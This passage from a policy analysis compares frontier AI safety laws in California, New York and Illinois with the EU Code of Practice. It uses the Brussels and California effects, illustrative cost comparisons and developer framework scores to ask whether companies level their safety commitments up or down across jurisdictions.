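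Companies also pressed for uniform rules. OpenAI asked Newsom in 2025 to recognise compliance with the EU Code, and in 2026 it called for a national framework based on what the three state laws have in common. Anthropic designed its proposal for use at federal, state or international level, and it praised SB 53 after Newsom signed it. These statements of what companies wanted do not prove that lobbying produced any particular clause. More direct evidence comes from California, where Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53.

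Uniformity also suited the politicians. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the New York and California bills raised concerns about a compliance patchwork while they still differed. Opponents of state regulation cited the same concern in arguing that Congress should override the states, so matching laws weakened their case. When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

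Finally, the laws codified much of what companies already did, as New York's legislature acknowledged in its findings. This is probably the best explanation for the four duties that CSIS found in all the laws, because legislators meet less resistance when they require a document that companies already produce than when they require a new kind of test. It does not explain the Illinois audit or the 72-hour deadline, neither of which was existing practice.

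### A common floor or the least that everyone would accept

CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" among the parties. The bills' history supports this view well. Legislators dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and New York dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. Maximum fines also fell. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that took $150 million of computing, that is up to $15 million for a first violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

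Codifying existing practice also has a weakness if the practice is poor. CSIS cites a tracker from the Midas Project that grades companies on how well they keep the Seoul Commitments. Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

The loss of the deployment ban matters most when a company and the public disagree about a danger. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model could find security flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this decision and another company might have released the model.

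Supporters of the common text can answer that SB 1047 is an unusual basis for comparison. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Compared with the period before 2026, when no American state required a framework, the three laws are a clear advance. A shared minimum is also useful only if legislators can add to it, as Illinois did with its audit requirement. Illinois left the shared definitions unchanged, so a developer can keep its existing risk categories and thresholds. It also protected the audit requirement. The amendment of 11 May would have let a federal standard on incident reporting satisfy the state's reporting rules, but the final law accepts only a federal standard that also requires audits.

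"Common denominator" better describes the laws of 2025, when neither California nor New York ended up with an audit requirement or a deployment ban. The Illinois law shows that the common text can become stricter, but so far it has gained only one stricter provision, a check on whether companies keep promises they wrote themselves.

The idea of outside review is also spreading. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted laws based on independent verification organisations. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, includes a similar arrangement, with a federal body licensing the organisations. But the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, so if Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois might never receive its first audit report.

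## Whether a shared document follows the strictest or the weakest rule

The three state laws are now very similar but not identical, and the EU Code requires more than any of them on most topics. Where the rules differ, a company with one document can lawfully apply either the strictest rule everywhere or each rule only where it is law. Applying the weakest rule everywhere would break the stricter ones. But the company can delete promises that no law requires, so its overall standards could still fall.

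### The California effect and the Brussels effect

Car makers have faced a similar choice. To sell in California, a large market, they have to meet its strict environmental rules. It is often cheaper to build every car to the Californian standard than to run two production lines. David Vogel described this "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995). Other states sometimes then copy the rule. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, counts 17 states and the District of Columbia that have adopted California's vehicle emission standards. Together they make up more than 40% of the American car market. ICLE objects that this sets a national standard that was never decided nationally, and that people who never voted for the rule have to pay for it.

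Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, applied the idea to the EU and called it the Brussels effect. She argued that European rules can spread around the world without a treaty if five conditions hold:

- The market is large. A company will pay to adapt if it would lose more by leaving. American car makers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU directive on scrapped vehicles barely affected them, but it did affect Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold many.
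- The regulator has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- The government wants strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. Capital can move, so a high tax on financial trades may only send the trading elsewhere.
- Companies cannot legally, technically or economically keep different standards in different places. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

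The first four conditions mostly hold for AI developers in Europe. Most leading Western developers sell there, and their customers will not move to escape the AI Act. The AI Office has been able to impose fines since August, but it may not have enough staff to check every company closely. The EU Code is usually the strictest text, although New York and Illinois set a single 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and only Illinois requires an audit.

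Bradford also considers the case where one regulator is stricter on one point and another is stricter on a second. A company that cannot separate its markets may then end up following a stricter standard than either regulator set. Cedar's joint clause on model weights, for example, is stricter than any one law requires because it combines the EU's list of attackers, New York's level of detail and the states' protection against unauthorised changes.

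The opposing argument is the "race to the bottom", in which companies move to places with lax rules and governments weaken their own rules to keep them. Bradford replies that businesses have not moved to pollution havens in large numbers, though she accepts that some examples remain. The argument is strongest where a company can avoid a rule by moving. Dogwood, whose staff are the only users of its model, could stay outside New York's law by keeping all development and use out of the state, but Cedar could not do this without giving up its customers there.

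Historical evidence supports neither theory completely. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, which introduces ten essays that grew out of Vogel's work, reports that the essays found both movement towards stricter standards and continued differences between countries. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used data on American states' pollution-control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". One possible reason is that a factory can follow the rules of the one state it is in, while a car maker sells the same model in every state.

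### When a company can split a practice by region

In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that non-divisibility does "the most analytical work" in her theory. She gave several reasons why a company might be unable or unwilling to split its practices between markets. Some are legal, as when two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Others are technical, as when engineers build privacy protections into a product's design. Even where separate versions are technically possible, they may be too expensive. A company may also not want to tell some customers that it protects them less well than Europeans.

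Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to a draft of the AI Act. They expected splitting to be expensive when a European rule changes a basic feature early in development, because the company then has to maintain two versions of its technology. They thought rules on risk management, record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity were especially likely to spread for products that the draft classed as high-risk. The draft had no special duties for general-purpose models, but they suggested that developers of these models might follow European rules anyway, so that products built on the models would comply by default.

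The choice can be written as an inequality. Let *E* be the extra cost per year of following the strictest rule in places that do not require it. Let *S* be the cost per year of running separate practices. A developer that considers only cost will follow the strictest rule everywhere when:

*E* < *S*

Suppose Cedar runs its model in ten data centres, three of them in Europe. (All the figures here are invented.) Bringing one data centre up to the security standard of the EU Code costs $4 million a year, so including the seven outside Europe costs an extra $28 million a year (*E*). Cedar would gain little by protecting only the European three, because all ten hold the same weights and a thief could copy them from any of the other seven. To separate the practices properly, Cedar would need a different model for Europe, which would cost $300 million a year to train and maintain (*S*). Because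 *E* is far below *S*, Cedar adopts the European standard everywhere.

Incident reports are much easier to split. Suppose 20 events a year are reportable under the EU Code but not under any of the state laws. If Cedar sent full reports on all of them to California, New York and Illinois, it would file 60 extra reports a year. At $20,000 each for legal review and follow-up questions, these would cost $1.2 million (*E*). A small team can sort the events by law for $300,000 a year (*S*). *E* is four times *S* here, so Cedar reports each event only where it must.

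| Invented yearly costs | Weight security | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| *E*: strictest rule everywhere | $28 million | $1.2 million |
| *S*: separate practices | $300 million | $300,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Strictest rule everywhere | Each rule where it applies |

A published promise has costs separate from those of the practice it describes. For example, Cedar's six-monthly external evaluations also benefit American users, who use the same model, so extending the practice to them costs nothing. But if Cedar also makes the promise in its state frameworks, missing one deadline could bring up to $3 million in fines. With a 10% chance of missing a deadline each year, the expected fines could reach $300,000 a year. Paying a lawyer to try to limit the promise to the EU would cost much less.

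Cedar would then follow the strictest rule everywhere but promise to do so only in Europe. A framework can therefore make a company's practices look more divided by region than they are.

### Which of OpenAI's promises apply everywhere

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a good test of this reasoning because it is used for both California and EU law, but some of its promises apply only in the EU. In this table, "covered models" means frontier models under California's law and systemic-risk models under the AI Act.

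| Promise | Scope in OpenAI's framework | Strictest source |
|---|---|---|
| Not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless further safeguards reduce it enough | All covered models | EU Code |
| To use safety margins, and record why the risks are acceptable | All covered models | EU Code |
| To encrypt unreleased weights, control access and test security | All covered models | EU Code |
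| To assess the framework at least every 12 months | All covered models | EU Code |
| To publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | All covered models | State laws |
| To report incidents | As each law requires | Depends on the incident |
| To update a model report when the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | Models subject to the AI Act | EU Code |
| To write and carry out a plan to correct failures to follow the framework | EU Code only | EU Code |
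| To have the Irish company's board oversee systemic risk | "For EU purposes" | EU Code |

OpenAI writes that it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it is unclear where this promise applies. The promise follows the paragraph about models subject to the AI Act, and one of its exceptions cites the EU Code, but it has no stated regional limit. California's Attorney General could read it as a promise about every covered model.

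Most of the table fits the inequality. OpenAI describes one set of security controls and one process for judging risk, both of which would be expensive to duplicate. For incidents, it uses a single internal plan to detect and investigate a broad range of events, then checks which laws require a report. The company therefore separates only the filing, which is cheaper than the investigation.

The first two rows matter most. SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from deploying a model with unacceptable risks, but OpenAI has applied the European rule to all its covered models in a document that California can enforce. We would expect this from the Brussels effect, although OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

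OpenAI limits its promise to "draft and implement" a plan for correcting failures to the EU, and the amount of work involved does not explain this limit well. If OpenAI found that staff had skipped a required test, it would presumably fix the procedure for the whole company, so extending the promise to California would add little work. Liability is a plausible reason, since the promise would give California something else to enforce. OpenAI does not explain the limit, and its drafters may have just copied each duty from the law that contains it.

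The limit on updates to model reports probably has little practical effect, because it excludes only models outside the AI Act, and OpenAI sells its main models in Europe. It would matter for a model that OpenAI offered only in the United States.

The difference between regions is probably larger than the table shows, because OpenAI's unpublished EU framework may contain other promises that apply only in the EU.

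### How Anthropic divides its promises

Anthropic divides its promises between its compliance framework and its voluntary policy, mainly by legal status. This table is based on the company's Transparency Hub.

| Group | Examples in the hub | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Assessing five groups of risks, including harmful manipulation; protecting model weights; responding to incidents | Risk assessment covers "our frontier models"; no regional limit given |
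| Voluntary policy | Thresholds for AI that automates research; risk reports every three to six months, with outside review | Company-wide |
| Promises limited to the EU | None | Not applicable |

The clearest sign of European influence is the inclusion of manipulation, a risk the state laws mostly leave out. Anthropic includes it in the framework it uses for SB 53 and, according to the hub, assesses it under that framework for its frontier models, not just those it sells in Europe.

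The hub also describes security in the same terms for every region. Two people must take part in controlling access to a model, and Anthropic checks each user's permission and requires more than one form of identification. This matches the prediction for weight security. But the hub is a summary and could easily leave out regional limits, so it is weaker evidence than the wording of OpenAI's framework.

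The two companies use different methods to keep American authorities from enforcing some of their promises. In its compliance framework, OpenAI limits a few promises to the EU, and both companies put others in a voluntary policy. A reader who looked only for regional labels would miss the second method.

### What framework scores show

Framework scores are another way to test whether the laws are raising standards. The most detailed come from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gave twelve companies a median score of only 18%. Its 65 criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

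A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined score was 75% and the median 20%. Companies can borrow governance practices such as risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation, so many of the low scores probably reflect a choice rather than a technical obstacle. If the laws are pulling frameworks upwards, governance should be one of the first areas to improve.

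Nobody has published a second round of these scores since the new compliance frameworks appeared. The best comparison over time comes from two editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which panels of experts graded companies' safety frameworks. The earlier edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the later one, published in July, used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the percentage scores beside the two letter grades.

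| Developer | Percentage score, 65 criteria | Framework grade, November 2025 | Framework grade, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Anthropic and Meta improved, Google DeepMind and xAI got worse, and OpenAI stayed the same. The average for these five companies barely rose, from 1.90 to 1.94 on the index's scale, where a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3. The reviewers found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

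#### What the scores cannot show

The grades are weak evidence of whether the laws caused any of these changes. The November edition is an imperfect baseline because the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and Newsom had already signed SB 53, so companies may already have started rewriting their frameworks. The June edition came too early to include xAI's current framework, and OpenAI had published its own only six days before the cut-off.

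The reviewers also changed, from eight people for the first edition to seven for the second, with six in common. Each could decide how much weight to give the evidence. Alibaba's grade rose from F to D- even though it had still not published a framework, and the reviewers attributed its rating largely to Chinese regulation. A one-step change in another company's grade may therefore mean very little.

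Researchers also lack a good comparison group. All five developers in the table face the American laws and sell in Europe. They also compete with one another and have released much more capable models since 2025. To separate these influences, a researcher would need similar companies that the laws do not cover. The Chinese developers differ in too many other ways to serve as that comparison.

Public grades also do not reflect confidential work. Mistral, which signed the EU Code, received an F because it had published no framework, but it may have given the AI Office one that the reviewers could not see.

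Finally, a better document does not guarantee better safety work. The index separately grades the tests that companies carry out. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-, but its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+. The percentage scores have the same limit because they measure what companies promise. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them.

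### Levelling up, levelling down or both

On an optimistic view, the strictest rules are spreading. The GW Regulatory Studies Center predicted in July that many frontier developers would follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with the EU's data-protection law. The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because it made a European rule enforceable in California. Anthropic's treatment of manipulation also supports this view.

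But these promises may only record what the companies already did. Before the compliance frameworks appeared, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had given OpenAI and Anthropic 75% each for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model. The comparison with data protection is also limited, because engineers often build privacy into a product that everyone uses, whereas lawyers can restrict a promise to one region with a few words.

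A pessimist would say that companies treat the law's requirements as the most they need to do. OpenAI describes its framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements". Meanwhile, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped voluntary pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

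Some companies had already weakened the wording of their frameworks in 2025. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had based one threshold on AI research progressing at about twice its 2020–2024 rate, but changed the wording to "substantially accelerating" progress. Its framework also began to let the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. If every company did this, one company's lower standard could give the others a reason to lower theirs.

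Voluntary standards have fallen, but this evidence does not show that the laws caused it. Both 2025 revisions came before Newsom signed SB 53. Fear of SB 53's penalties also does not easily explain why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, because that commitment was in its voluntary policy. Anthropic blamed competition, and some of the other companies' revised pledges also depend on what competitors do. The race to the bottom is mainly among companies, since the states have not been weakening their laws to attract developers.

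The laws may still have made the retreat easier. A company that drops a voluntary promise can now point to the framework the law requires as proof that it takes safety seriously. There is no direct evidence that any company reasoned this way, but a regulator should not assume that companies will keep voluntary promises that go beyond the legal minimum.

The evidence best fits a mixed outcome. Companies have reason to apply the strictest rule everywhere to work they cannot split by jurisdiction, such as securing model weights and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. They follow local rules for work they can easily split, such as filing reports. Competition can lead companies to weaken promises that no law requires.

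Predicting a mixed outcome is useful only if the prediction specifies which duties will spread, because otherwise almost any result would fit it. The prediction would be wrong, for example, if developers began to protect the same model's weights less well in American data centres than in European ones, or if they routinely sent California the detailed incident reports they write for the AI Office. The evidence also comes mainly from two companies' descriptions of their own practices. OpenAI's EU-only plan to correct failures shows that cost is not the only influence on where a promise applies.

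The Illinois audit will be a better test. An auditor who examines Cedar's security for Illinois has to examine the same controls that protect its users in California and Europe, and anyone can read the published report. Because of this non-divisibility, one state's audit should affect practice everywhere from 2028. But the audit also gives developers a reason to promise less. If their frameworks become vaguer during 2027 while outside evaluators find no change in their safety work, the audit will have weakened only the documents.
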